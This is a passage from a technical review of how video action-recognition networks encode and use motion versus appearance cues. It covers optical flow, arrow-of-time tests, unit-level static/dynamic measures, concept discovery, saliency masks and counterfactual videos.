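Flow had a clear advantage with 8 examples and almost none with 16, except on Something-Something, where every network did badly. On UCF101 with 16 examples, flow alone did slightly worse than colour. This fits the idea that a network using flow doesn't have to learn about different shirts and lighting, which matters most when examples are scarce.

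Motion history helped on HMDB51 and UCF101 but hurt on Something-Something, where labels depend more on what happens to an object. The differences are small, but they are what one would expect if silhouettes help on the older datasets and do little to distinguish "opening" from "closing".

In a third test, the networks trained on labelled clips from either HMDB51 or UCF101 and unlabelled clips from the other, using 12 classes that the two datasets share. The flow network scored 91.60% when moving to UCF101 and 82.84% when moving to HMDB51, compared with 85.47% and 76.20% for R(2+1)D. Flow was not the only difference between them, because the flow network also learned from written class labels and descriptions. Leaving this text out lowered its score by 3.5 points in one direction and 1.1 in the other on the first split of the data.

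In separate privacy tests, Benschop and colleagues measured what leaks into flow by training networks to predict personal attributes on 515 HMDB51 videos. They scored the networks with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For skin colour, an image transformer given colour frames scored 0.36 and I3D given flow scored 0.20, close to the 0.16 from always guessing the most common answer. For gender, the transformer scored 0.38 and I3D scored 0.33, but predicting from the action label alone also scored 0.38, so this result doesn't show whether flow reveals anything about gender beyond what the action reveals.

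The same image transformer scored 0.08 on skin colour when it received flow, worse than always giving the most common answer. The researchers attributed this to the network's unfamiliarity with flow. If they had tested only that network, flow would have looked safer than it is.

None of this rules out shortcuts in the motion stream. Benschop and colleagues note that camera motion, viewpoint and the size of the person can still reveal the setting. If camera operators pan when filming golf in all three datasets, a pan would still predict golf when the classifier is tested on a different dataset, and good transfer would hide the shortcut.

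### Telling forwards from backwards

A reversed clip contains exactly the same frames as the original, so a model that ignores their order gives the same answer to both. If the task is to tell whether a clip is playing forwards or backwards, that model gets one of the two right and scores 50%. Wei and colleagues' network did much better on this task, partly by using black bars and camera movement.

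Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, tested whether ten video-language models could tell if a clip was playing forwards or backwards. They used three-second clips from an earlier study of human perception, leaving out repetitive movements because people can't judge their direction reliably. The remaining 212 clips showed events such as falling objects, explosions and people walking, each in both directions. People were right 89.2% of the time.

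GPT-4.1 did best without examples, at 60.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 61.1% with its reasoning set to low effort. GPT-5 scored 56.1%, and most of the openly available models scored about 50%. With 424 videos, guessing would usually give between 45% and 55%, so the best models seem to detect something, but not much.

Many models were biased towards one answer. GPT-4o labelled 87% of the videos "forward". People share this bias to some extent. In the original study, they misjudged 39% of reversed clips and 9% of normal ones.

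Matta and colleagues tried several remedies. Giving GPT-4.1 all 30 frames per second instead of 4 raised its accuracy by only half a percentage point, so missing frames were not the main problem. Longer reasoning lowered Gemini's accuracy to 58.7%. Training two Qwen models on up to 5,000 labelled clips made their answers more balanced but left their accuracy near 50%.

Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, found a likely reason for that last failure. They froze the video-processing parts of several models and trained a small classifier on their features to tell whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards. The training clips came from Something-Something v2, and the test clips came from the same set of 212 as before. Accuracy reached 88.8% with features from V-JEPA, which processes frames together, but was about 50% with features from the Qwen models, which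 process frames mostly one at a time.

The classifier may explain part of that difference. It takes a weighted average of the features from all frames. If nothing in the features marks a frame's position, the average is the same in both directions, and the score has to be 50%. DINOv2, an image network, scored exactly 50.0%. A classifier that compared frames might get more out of the Qwen features, as Feng and colleagues' classifier did when they looked for camera movements.

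Good video features did not guarantee an accurate model. InternVideo2's features gave 81.1% accuracy before its developers aligned them with text, but a complete video-language model built on InternVideo2 scored 50.0%, even after training on the task. Han and colleagues traced much of the loss to the module that compresses the video features before they reach the language model. Accuracy rose to 95.1% when they replaced it with one that compressed space but kept all the time steps. Compressing time instead gave 91.8%. With a quarter as many features, the gap widened to 92.0% for compressing space against 78.8% for compressing time.

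Their best complete model scored 98.1%, while the same design without any training on playback direction scored 50.7%. The low scores of 2025 were therefore not due to a general limit of video-language models. But a score above the human one also calls for the checks that Wei and colleagues made, because black bars or typical zooms could help a model more than they help a person. The 95.1% is a little more reassuring because that model trained only on Something-Something, so it would not have learned cues peculiar to the test footage.

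Learning to judge direction carried over only partly to other questions. It improved results by up to 6.0 points on questions about direction in VITATECS and by up to 1.3 points on TVBench, but made little difference on two general benchmarks. Xue and colleagues used a more general form of training that rewards a model for answering correctly and for changing its answer when the video runs backwards. They report a relative gain of 65.9% on Vinoground, one of the benchmarks their own measure had identified as sensitive to direction. A model could earn the second reward by changing its answers arbitrarily, so gains in correct answers are better evidence than greater sensitivity to reversal.

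## What units inside the network encode

Scrambling a clip can show that a network depends on a kind of information, but not where the network encodes it. To find out, researchers measure the responses of individual units. A unit is one channel of a layer, consisting of a learned filter and the grid of values it produces. Its response to a clip is the average of those values. In a golf classifier, one unit might respond to grass and another to the arc of a swing.

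### Measuring static and dynamic information

In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) compared units' responses to pairs of altered clips. A longer account, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022, extended 2024), adds models and experiments.

The clips in a static pair contain the same frames in different orders. The clips in a dynamic pair show the same movement, but software has repainted them in different artistic styles, which changes their colours and textures. A unit that responds to green grass should respond similarly to a golf clip and its shuffled copy, but differently when the fairway changes colour. A unit that responds to the arc of the swing should do the opposite.

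For each unit $i$ and each kind of pair $F$, the researchers correlate the response to the first clip, $z_1^F(i)$, with the response to the second, $z_2^F(i)$, over many pairs:

$$r_F(i) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(z_1^F(i),\, z_2^F(i)\big)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\big(z_1^F(i)\big)\,\mathrm{Var}\big(z_2^F(i)\big)}}.$$

A high correlation suggests that the unit encodes something the two clips share. Averaging over the $N$ units in a layer gives a score $S_F$, and the scores determine how many units to assign to each kind of information:

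$$S_F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_F(i), \qquad N_F = N\,\frac{e^{S_F}}{e^{S_{\text{static}}} + e^{S_{\text{dynamic}}} + e^{S_{\text{identical}}}}.$$

The identical score, used as a baseline, is always 1 because it pairs each clip with itself. If a layer of 2,048 units has a static score of 0.8 and a dynamic score of 0.4, the exponentials of the static, dynamic and identical scores are 2.23, 1.49 and 2.72. Dividing the units in proportion to these values gives about 708 static units, 475 dynamic units and 865 for the baseline.

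Both papers print $S_F$ as a sum over units rather than an average, but they state that the identical score is 1. A sum would make it 2,048 in this layer. The sum comes from *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020), which gives its baseline a score of $N$. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) describes the same sum and baseline for image networks. Using that sum and baseline in the example would assign practically every unit to the baseline.

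The published results also suggest that the scores are averages rather than sums. One network's last layer has a dynamic share of 21.4% and a static share of 38.4%, which correspond to average correlations of about 0.37 and 0.95. If the scores were sums, the average dynamic correlation would have to be 0.9997.

Averaging keeps the shares within a narrow range. Even if the static score is 1 and the dynamic score is 0, the formula assigns 15.5% of the units to dynamic information. The highest possible share, if neither score is negative, is 42.2%. A dynamic share of 21% therefore does not mean that a fifth of the units encode movement, and a difference of three points is more significant than it would be on a scale from 0 to 100%.

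Kowal and colleagues also count units directly. They call a unit static if only its static correlation exceeds 0.5, dynamic if only its dynamic correlation does, joint if both do, and residual if neither does.

Joint units are the hardest to interpret. Shuffling or repainting the frames doesn't remove a golfer's outline, so a unit that responds to the outline could count as joint even though the outline is static. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully separate shape from movement, and optical flow has the same problem. Dynamic units are better evidence of sensitivity to movement because their responses depend on frame order. But the movement may not be part of the action, since a unit that responds to camera pans could also count as dynamic.

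### Single networks and SlowFast

Kowal and colleagues first measured networks that take only colour frames, all trained on Kinetics-400. The single-stream networks mostly had static and joint units in their last layer. I3D and Slow-Only had about the same dynamic share as C2D, whose filters cover one frame at a time. Since C2D can hardly represent movement, its dynamic share probably comes from shapes that survive the repainting, and the same could be true of much of the dynamic share in I3D and Slow-Only.

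In the transformers, TimeSformer and MViT, the dynamic share rose until about the middle layer and then levelled off or fell slightly. Almost all of their units were static or joint.

SlowFast's fast pathway had many dynamic units, and a significant number still counted as dynamic when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.8. The pathway encoded more dynamic information than Fast-Only, a similar network trained without the slow pathway. Training the two pathways together may let the fast one specialise in dynamic information, because the slow one can supply the colours and textures.

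The connections between the pathways also affect the slow pathway. Its dynamic share was 3.3 percentage points higher than that of Slow-Only, which lacks those connections. In a version that used half as many frames, the last layer's dynamic share was 24.2%, compared with 21.6% for Slow-Only. Features from SlowFast's slow pathway therefore encode dynamic information as well as appearance, and an auditor who removed the fast pathway's output only at the end would leave some of its contribution in place.

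### Segmentation models with optical flow

To study models that use optical flow, Kowal and colleagues chose video object segmentation, in which a model outlines the main objects in a video. They compared three two-stream models that each take one colour frame and one flow field. They made static pairs by keeping the frame and randomly changing the direction and speed of the flow, and dynamic pairs by keeping the flow and repainting the frame.

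All three models merge their streams at several depths. MATNet also sends motion features into the appearance stream, and RTNet sends features in both directions. FusionSeg has no such cross-connections.

Most of the deeper merged layers favoured static information. MATNet had the most dynamic units in its last merged layer, while FusionSeg and RTNet had more joint ones. Static bias increased with depth in RTNet's motion stream but changed much less in those of FusionSeg and MATNet. Kowal and colleagues attribute RTNet's increase to its two-way connections. The increase is a form of leakage inside the network, because RTNet's deeper motion features can contain information from the colour frame even if the flow field contains none.

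MATNet kept its larger number of dynamic units when Kowal and colleagues retrained it without its boundary-refinement module or without extra YouTube footage. This suggests that the cross-connections between its appearance and motion streams are responsible, but they can't be the whole explanation, because RTNet also has them and has few dynamic units. The project page for *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022) reports that a model with two-way connections encoded more dynamic information without RTNet's pretraining on the DUTS dataset. When the researchers changed only the direction of the connections, the two-way version had slightly less dynamic bias than the one-way version. Pretraining may therefore matter more than direction.

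They also tested the models on MoCA, a set of videos of camouflaged animals that are hard to see until they move. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and true outlines, as a percentage.

| Model | Cross-connections | Overlap on MoCA |
|---|---|---|
| FusionSeg, modified | None | 42.3 |
| RTNet | Both ways | 60.7 |
| MATNet, original | Motion to appearance | 64.2 |
| MATNet, retrained | Motion to appearance | 67.3 |
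| MATNet, retrained without YouTube footage | Motion to appearance | 54.7 |

The original MATNet did better than FusionSeg and RTNet, as expected from its dynamic units. But the version trained without YouTube footage did worse than RTNet despite having more dynamic units, so a model can encode movement and still perform poorly on a task that requires it.

### Static bias in Diving48

Li, Li and Vasconcelos designed Diving48 so that objects and scenery would reveal little about the type of dive. If recognising the dives depends on movement, networks trained on Diving48 should encode more dynamic information than networks trained on Kinetics. Kowal and colleagues tested this with Slow-Only and Fast-Only. The table shows the published shares for each network's last layer and the average correlations calculated from them for this report.

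| Network | Training data | Dynamic share | Static share | Implied dynamic correlation | Implied static correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | Kinetics-400 | 21.4% | 38.4% | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Slow-Only | Diving48 | 23.1% | 34.0% | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Slow-Only | Something-Something v2 | 23.6% | 32.6% | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Fast-Only | Kinetics-400 | 27.3% | 30.9% | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Fast-Only | Diving48 | 23.8% | 27.3% | 0.28 | 0.42 |
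| Fast-Only | Something-Something v2 | 28.5% | 23.0% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Both networks trained on Diving48 encoded more static than dynamic information. Fast-Only's dynamic share was lower on Diving48 than on Kinetics. Slow-Only's was slightly higher, almost entirely because its static correlation was lower. Its implied dynamic correlation barely changed.

The dynamic share exceeded the static share only in Fast-Only trained on Something-Something. Slow-Only's dynamic share on Something-Something was 28.2% in the 2022 paper, well above its share on Kinetics, but 23.6% in the extended version of the study.

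Kowal and colleagues then trained and tested both networks on shuffled frames. Accuracy fell much more on Something-Something than on Diving48 or Kinetics. This is stronger evidence than the shares because it shows directly that networks can learn to classify many Diving48 clips without the correct frame order. The researchers concluded that Something-Something is the better test of whether a model captures dynamic information.

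A network trained on Diving48 can have static units without taking a shortcut. Body position is part of what the label means, and a single frame can show it, such as when a diver is folded at the waist. Li, Li and Vasconcelos tested the dataset for bias with object, scene and person features, which may miss the poses that a network learns when it trains on dives. Their test could therefore find low bias even though a trained network has static units.

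Training on Diving48 also produced many residual units, which Kowal and colleagues interpret as a sign that factors other than static and dynamic information matter. That is hard to reconcile with their definitions, since information comes either from single frames or from comparing several. The residual units could also arise because the clips are too similar. Every clip shows a pool and a diver, so a unit's response may vary little between clips. The changes caused by shuffling or repainting could then lower both correlations. This would also make comparisons between datasets less reliable, because each model's correlations came from clips similar to its own training data.

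### Encoding a cue and using it

A unit's response to grass does not show that the unit affects the prediction, because later layers may give it little weight. Feng and colleagues' classifiers for camera movement have the same limitation.

Kowal and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses its dynamic units by setting the responses of selected units to zero in the last layer of a SlowFast model trained on Something-Something. Removing 70% of the dynamic units reduced performance by 5% more than removing static ones. The model therefore used its dynamic units, although the difference was modest.

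They also removed units from MATNet's merged layers and tested it on the camouflaged animals. In one layer, removing the 40% of units with the most static bias reduced the score to zero, even though the task depends on movement. Those units may have encoded shapes that the model needed to draw an outline. The comparison with random removal is less convincing here than for SlowFast, because the researchers chose the "random" units from those with the least bias towards the layer's dominant kind of information. They did so because fully random removal often caused large losses in the middle layers.

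Training can also target static and dynamic units. Kowal and colleagues' StaticDropout temporarily switches off units during training, and is more likely to switch off those whose responses stay similar when the frames are shuffled. They tested it on Something-Something v2 and on SomethingElse, a version in which an action's training and test clips show different objects. With ordinary dropout, which switches off units at random, about 18% of units were dynamic on each dataset. StaticDropout raised this to between 34% and 80%, but its largest gain in accuracy over ordinary dropout was only 1.4 percentage points.

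The setting that produced 80% dynamic units was slightly less accurate than ordinary dropout. Some of the increase in dynamic units was to be expected, since StaticDropout selects units using the same correlation the researchers later use to count them. But accuracy on shuffled frames also fell sharply, so the networks had become more dependent on frame order. On SomethingElse, StaticDropout helped with rare classes but did slightly worse than ordinary dropout on common ones.

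### Finding the input that excites a unit

The static and dynamic measure can only sort units into categories chosen in advance, so it could classify a unit as dynamic but not show whether the unit responds to a swing or a camera pan. Activation maximisation is more specific because it searches for an input that makes one unit respond as strongly as possible.

Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues (2018), in *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?*, applied it to a two-stream network with cross-stream fusion, trained on UCF101. They start with random noise as both the colour frame and the optical flow. They then calculate how a small change to each input value would affect the chosen unit, adjust the values to increase its response, and repeat. The network's weights stay fixed. In simplified form, the search looks for

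$$\mathbf{x}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\frac{a_c(\mathbf{x})}{A_c} - \lambda R(\mathbf{x})\right],$$

where $a_c(\mathbf{x})$ is the response of unit $c$ to input $\mathbf{x}$, $A_c$ puts different units on a similar scale, and $R$ is a penalty with weight $\lambda$. Without the penalty, the search can produce patterns that look nothing like real video. One part of $R$ discourages extreme values, and the other discourages abrupt changes:

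$$R_{\text{smooth}}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum\left[\kappa\left((\nabla_u \mathbf{x})^2 + (\nabla_v \mathbf{x})^2\right) + \chi\,(\nabla_t \mathbf{x})^2\right].$$

The first two differences are between horizontally and vertically neighbouring pixels, and the third is between consecutive frames. A large $\chi$ therefore produces slow movement, and $\chi = 0$ allows any speed.

One unit in the layer that merges the streams responded to coloured blobs in the frame and moving circles in the flow, a combination that would fit billiards. When the researchers removed the penalty on rapid change in the flow, the preferred flow became a burst of movement in several directions, like balls scattering after a shot. The preferred colour frame also changed, although its penalty stayed the same. If the unit simply added separate responses to appearance and motion, its preferred frame should not depend on the flow.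 The change suggests that the unit responds to combinations of the two, though this kind of search can also settle on different images for other reasons.

Another merged unit seemed to correspond to playing the tabla, a pair of hand drums. Its preferred input for slow movement had a skin-coloured blob, perhaps a drummer's head, where the flow moved sideways. For fast movement, the preferred input had a drum shape and rapid oscillation where the hands would strike. Other units appeared to be shared by several classes, such as different ball sports. In each case, people had to guess what the blobs represented.

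Units in the final layer are easier to interpret because each corresponds to a known class. The network distinguished "apply lipstick" from "apply eye makeup" with over 90% accuracy on each, which surprised Feichtenhofer and colleagues because the classes look similar. The units' preferred inputs suggest that the network used eye movement to tell them apart. The lipstick unit responded to moving eyes in the optical flow, whereas the eyes tend to stay still in eye-makeup clips.

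Eye movement is a spurious cue for applying lipstick, since someone can put it on while staring straight ahead. The cue is in the motion input and on the person's face, so replacing the background or stabilising the camera would not remove it. Testing whether the network uses dynamic information would not expose it either, because a network that relies on eye movement would pass.

The picture shows that moving eyes can excite the lipstick unit, but not how much they affect predictions on real clips. A direct test would remove the eyes' own movement from the flow in lipstick clips, leaving the movement of the head and hands. If the network relies on eye movement, its lipstick score should fall and its eye-makeup score should probably rise. Applying the same edit to a patch of cheek would show how much of the change came from the editing.

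The visualisations also suggested why the network confused brushing teeth with shaving a beard. Both class units responded to a long object moving near a face, but not to the details that distinguish a toothbrush from a razor. This explanation fits the network's errors, but visualisations chosen after the errors were known are weaker evidence than visualisations used to predict new errors.

### Concepts in video transformers

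A single unit may respond to several things, and a network may spread one cue over many units. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks for patterns across units. Its method, VTCD, needs neither a list of cues nor labelled examples.

VTCD first divides each video into regions that extend through space and time by grouping neighbouring parts with similar internal features. It then groups similar regions from different videos into concepts. In golf clips, one concept might cover fairways and another might follow the club. A person has to look at the regions in each concept and decide what they have in common.

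To estimate a concept's importance, one could mask its features and measure the loss of accuracy. This works poorly in transformers because other parts of the model often carry similar information. Masking one fairway concept might have little effect if another still encodes the grass. VTCD instead masks large random sets of concepts across all layers, thousands of times. The importance of concept $c_i$ is

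$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(A - A_k\right)\mathbb{1}[c_i \in C_k],$$

where $A$ is the normal accuracy, $A_k$ is the accuracy with the set $C_k$ masked, and the last term is 1 if the set includes $c_i$ and 0 otherwise. Concepts score highly if accuracy tends to fall a long way whenever they are masked.

The researchers tested the rankings on a transformer called VideoMAE by removing concepts in order of importance and averaging performance across the removals. With a good ranking, this average should be low when the most important concepts are removed first and high when they are removed last. Ranking concepts by masking them one at a time gave averages of 0.240 and 0.300, so the order hardly mattered. Ranking by masking random sets gave 0.157 and 0.607 when the concepts were formed the same way, and VTCD's own concepts gave 0.094 and 0.625. An audit that masked one concept at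 a time could therefore miss a model's dependence on a cue.

In a model that tracks hidden objects, VTCD found concepts for position in the early layers, containers and collisions in the middle layers, and objects hidden from view in the later layers. Some concepts appeared in several models trained differently. In an action classifier, removing the attention heads that VTCD ranked as least important raised accuracy by 4.3% and reduced computation by a third.

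A concept can be important to a classifier without being a shortcut. On ordinary golf clips, masking either the fairway concept or the club concept could lower accuracy. HAT's swapped clips could help show which concept is a shortcut. If the fairway concept supports a shortcut, masking it should make the model less likely to predict golf when a person doing something else appears on a golf course.

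## Explanations of single predictions

Analyses of units and concepts show how a network responds across many clips, but an auditor may also need to know why it labelled one clip "golf swing". The most common explanation is a saliency map, which scores each part of a clip by its influence on the prediction. Researchers usually display the scores as a heat map over the video.

### Why a single map is ambiguous

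Some methods compute the map from gradients, which measure how much a small change to each value would change the class score. The widely used Grad-CAM takes gradients with respect to the feature maps of a late layer, so its heat maps are coarse. Perturbation methods instead blur or hide parts of the clip and record how far the class score falls.

Suppose the map highlights a golfer's club. The network may have recognised the club's shape or the arc of its movement, and hiding the club removes both. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from baseball, where a highlighted batter could mean the network used the twist of the torso or the jersey and helmet.

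A related problem with maps of still images is that they show where the evidence is, but not which property of that area the classifier used. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) compares a classifier for pointy noses with one for big noses. Three gradient methods highlighted the same area for both, although the two classifiers tended to respond in opposite ways.

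*Explaining Basketball Shot Classifications with Grad-CAM* (2026) used such maps to audit a video classifier. In all 20 clips that the researchers inspected, the highest scores fell between the release of the ball and its landing, which is a relevant period for classifying a shot. But in three-fifths of the three-point shots, the map also highlighted the courtside crowd, though more faintly than the shooter, so the researchers could not rule out a shortcut. They also blurred a region that recurred in the maps and measured the change in accuracy. Blurring weakens both a region's appearance and its visible movement, so this test cannot separate their effects.

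### One mask for pixels and another for frames

*Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) tries to separate evidence from appearance and evidence from motion by fitting two masks to each prediction. Most of its tests use classifiers with separate outputs for the verb and the object, such as "put down" and "plate". A classifier that relies on the plate may fail when a hand covers it, while one that relies on the downward movement may fail when someone lowers a different object.

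The method leaves the trained classifier unchanged and works on eight frames of a clip. The appearance mask $M_a$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel in every frame. A pixel with a value of 1 stays sharp, and a pixel with a value of 0 comes from a heavily blurred copy $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\mathbf{x}^{\text{app}}_t = M_{a,t} \odot \mathbf{x}_t + (1-M_{a,t}) \odot \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_t.$$

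The motion mask has one value, $m_t$, for each frame. Frames with values above 0.5 stay, and a copy of another frame replaces each of the rest:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t = \begin{cases} \mathbf{x}^{\text{app}}_t & \text{if } m_t > 0.5,\\ \mathbf{x}^{\text{app}}_{j^*(t)} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad j^*(t) = \arg\max_{j \neq t}\; m_j\, e^{-(t-j)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The exponential, with $\sigma = 2$, gives more weight to nearby frames, and the factor $m_j$ to frames that the mask keeps. In an eight-frame clip that a classifier labelled "pour water", the mask kept frames 3 and 6, counting from 0. Frames 0 to 4 therefore showed frame 3, and frames 5 to 7 showed frame 6. Both kept frames showed a hand working the tap above a pot.

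To find the masks, the method starts with rough values and adjusts them 500 times to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_{\text{noun}}(\hat{\mathbf{x}}) - \log p_{\text{verb}}(\hat{\mathbf{x}}) + \text{penalties}.$$

The first two terms are small when the classifier still gives high probabilities to its original object and verb. The penalties discourage scattered pixels, masks larger than a set size, and sharp pixels in frames that the motion mask has discarded. Choosing one frame to copy gives no useful gradient, so the method calculates gradients as if it had blended the candidate frames.

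Something-Something v2 labels don't divide neatly into a verb and an object, so for classifiers trained on this dataset, Vasu and colleagues use the probability of the whole label. They also add a term that pulls the motion mask towards frames with more optical flow. This term introduces an assumption about which frames matter, although the resulting masks had a correlation of only 0.37 with the amount of flow.

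### Deletion, insertion and mask size

Vasu and colleagues tested the masks on 9,385 clips from EPIC-Kitchens-55 and 400 from EGTEA Gaze+, two sets of first-person kitchen videos, and on 200 from Something-Something v2. They compared the masks with STEP and Extremal Perturbation, which fit a single mask across space and time, and added a motion mask to each for a fuller comparison. They also tested a version of their own method with only one mask, called a unified mask.

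A deletion test removes evidence in the order a mask ranks it, starting with the highest, and averages the classifier's confidence along the way. A low score is good because it means the confidence fell quickly. An insertion test starts with the evidence removed and restores it in the same order, so a high score is good. The deletion test blurs pixels to remove appearance evidence and freezes frames to remove motion evidence, and the insertion test reverses these changes.

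The table shows results for TSM. The last two columns give the percentage of pixels and frames that each mask kept.

| Dataset | Method | Appearance deletion | Motion deletion | Appearance insertion | Motion insertion | Pixels kept | Frames kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | Two masks | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 10.3 | 24.5 |
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | Extremal Perturbation with motion mask | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 50.0 | 61.5 |
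| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | STEP with motion mask | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 70.2 | 89.8 |
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | Unified mask | 0.22 | – | 0.59 | – | 21.1 | – |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | Two masks | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 12.4 | 37.9 |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | Extremal Perturbation with motion mask | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 50.5 | 61.6 |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | STEP with motion mask | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 60.6 | 81.8 |
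| EGTEA Gaze+ | Unified mask | 0.43 | – | 0.81 | – | 20.2 | – |
| Something-Something v2 | Two masks | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 22.8 | 22.1 |
| Something-Something v2 | Extremal Perturbation with motion mask | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 52.0 | 64.4 |
| Something-Something v2 | STEP with motion mask | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 79.3 | 86.7 |
| Something-Something v2 | Unified mask | 0.18 | – | 0.39 | – | 51.1 | – |

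The two masks had the best deletion score in every case except appearance on Something-Something, and they were much smaller than the others. With TimeSformer, they had the best deletion scores on all three datasets. STEP or the unified mask had the best insertion scores with TSM.

Vasu and colleagues argue that insertion tests favour large masks. When they enlarged artificial masks from 5% to 60% of the clip without changing the share of well-chosen positions, insertion scores rose by 16–61%, while deletion scores changed by only 9–12%. But a good (low) deletion score can also mislead. With a very small penalty on sharp pixels in discarded frames, the motion deletion score on Something-Something fell to 0.026, but the insertion score also fell, to 0.042, because the motion mask had collapsed.

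The normal settings also work poorly on Something-Something. When Vasu and colleagues kept only the frames in the motion mask, TSM made its original prediction in 13% of clips, compared with 98% on EPIC-Kitchens. The mask kept an average of 22.1% of the eight frames, or fewer than two, and a clip made from a single frame contains no movement. The masks therefore identified frames that the prediction depended on, but often too few to reproduce it.

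The baselines also did better on one measure where Vasu and colleagues claim their method leads. They removed the evidence in each mask and counted how often the prediction changed. For TSM, their motion mask did best on all three datasets, although STEP nearly matched it on Something-Something. On EPIC-Kitchens, removing their appearance evidence changed the prediction in 44% of clips, compared with 87% for STEP with a motion mask. STEP had the advantage of removing about 70% of the pixels, but the result still contradicts their conclusion that their method leads for both kinds of evidence.

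### What the masks fail to separate

Blurring a moving club hides its movement as well as its shape, so the appearance mask may keep the club because of how it moves. Conversely, freezing can remove static information as well as movement. If only one frame shows the club, discarding that frame removes the club's appearance, and the motion mask may keep the frame because of that loss. The classifier's outputs don't fully separate appearance from motion either, since it may recognise the verb "wash" from a sink.

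Vasu and colleagues measured some of this mixing through the gradients that shape each mask. The object's probability is meant to guide the appearance mask, and the verb's probability is meant to guide the motion mask. For each mask, they divided the size of the unintended gradient by that of the intended one:

$$\text{leak}_a = \frac{\lVert \partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{verb}} / \partial M_a \rVert}{\lVert \partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{noun}} / \partial M_a \rVert}, \qquad
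\text{leak}_m = \frac{\lVert \partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{noun}} / \partial M_m \rVert}{\lVert \partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{verb}} / \partial M_m \rVert}.$$

A ratio of 0 would mean no mixing. Across 200 EGTEA clips, the median was 0.85 for the appearance mask and 1.23 for the motion mask, so the object typically influenced the motion mask more than the verb did. These figures come from the end of fitting, when the intended gradient is sometimes almost zero, which can inflate the ratio. Even so, Vasu and colleagues accept that the gradients do not separate cleanly.

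The motion mask also can't show which motion the classifier uses. It has one value per frame, and freezing a frame stops both the golfer and the camera. If the camera pans during the swing, the mask may keep those frames whether the classifier uses the swing or the pan. This matters especially for first-person video. The appearance mask doesn't settle whether the classifier uses the pan, because blurring the fairway hides both the grass and much of the visible pan.

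The masks can still help identify which predictions to investigate. Vasu and colleagues looked for verbs in EGTEA that the classifier predicted confidently while the motion mask kept few frames. In five clips labelled "wash", the mask kept an average of 0.8 frames, and the mean confidence in the verb was 89.5%. The classifier may have recognised washing from static cues such as the sink. Vasu and colleagues suggest testing this by freezing each clip at its most informative frame and checking whether the confidence stays high.

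Even that would show only that the classifier can recognise washing without movement, as with scrambled clips. Separating the sink from the act of washing would take a further test. None of the experiments uses a classifier with a known shortcut, so the deletion scores do not show whether an auditor could use the masks to find one.

### Counterfactual videos

Masks can only hide or freeze what is already in a clip. A counterfactual video shows what would have to happen for the classifier to predict another class. *Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) makes such videos with a generator that takes a first frame and a block of random noise. With the first frame fixed, different noise produces different continuations, so the same person might wave in one video and stagger in another.

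The method first adjusts the noise to make the generated video resemble the original. It then continues adjusting the noise until the classifier predicts the chosen class. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the generated video, $\mathbf{x}$ the original and $c$ the chosen class, the second stage minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log p_c(\hat{\mathbf{x}}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}(\hat{\mathbf{x}}, \mathbf{x}).$$

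The style term compares colour statistics that don't depend on position, so it penalises large changes in the overall colours but not a person's movement. The generator also helps to keep the result realistic, whereas activation maximisation may produce a preferred input that is hard to interpret.

Wang and colleagues first tested their method on artificial videos of one object moving up, down, left or right, in which no single frame reveals the direction. The method altered the object's path to match the chosen class and changed the prediction in 97% of cases, so it can edit motion.

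They then applied it to a video transformer trained on NTU RGB+D, a dataset of 60 actions. When they asked for videos that the classifier would label "kicking", the results showed a person stepping backward and nobody kicking. Many "kicking" clips in the training data showed two people, one kicking and the other stepping back to dodge, so the classifier had apparently learned to treat the dodge as evidence of a kick.

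Stepping backward, like the eye movement in the lipstick clips, is a spurious cue that tests of backgrounds or dynamic information could miss. No one had named the cue before the counterfactual videos revealed it, but a person still had to notice the pattern and look for its source.

The case is persuasive because the training data clearly explain the mistake, but it does not show how often the classifier makes this mistake on real footage. The classifier was also fairly weak, with 54.2% accuracy. An auditor could test it on real clips of people stepping backward, or remove the dodging person from real kicking clips and see whether the "kicking" score falls.

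An edited video can change a classifier's prediction without helping to explain it. Wang and colleagues also tried an adversarial attack, which adds faint noise designed to change the prediction. On a classifier of facial expressions, the attack succeeded every time and left the videos almost unchanged, so it beat their method on the standard measures of success and similarity, even though the noise meant nothing to a person. A generated video might also contain small artefacts that influence the classifier, so the visible movement may not be the whole cause of the new prediction.

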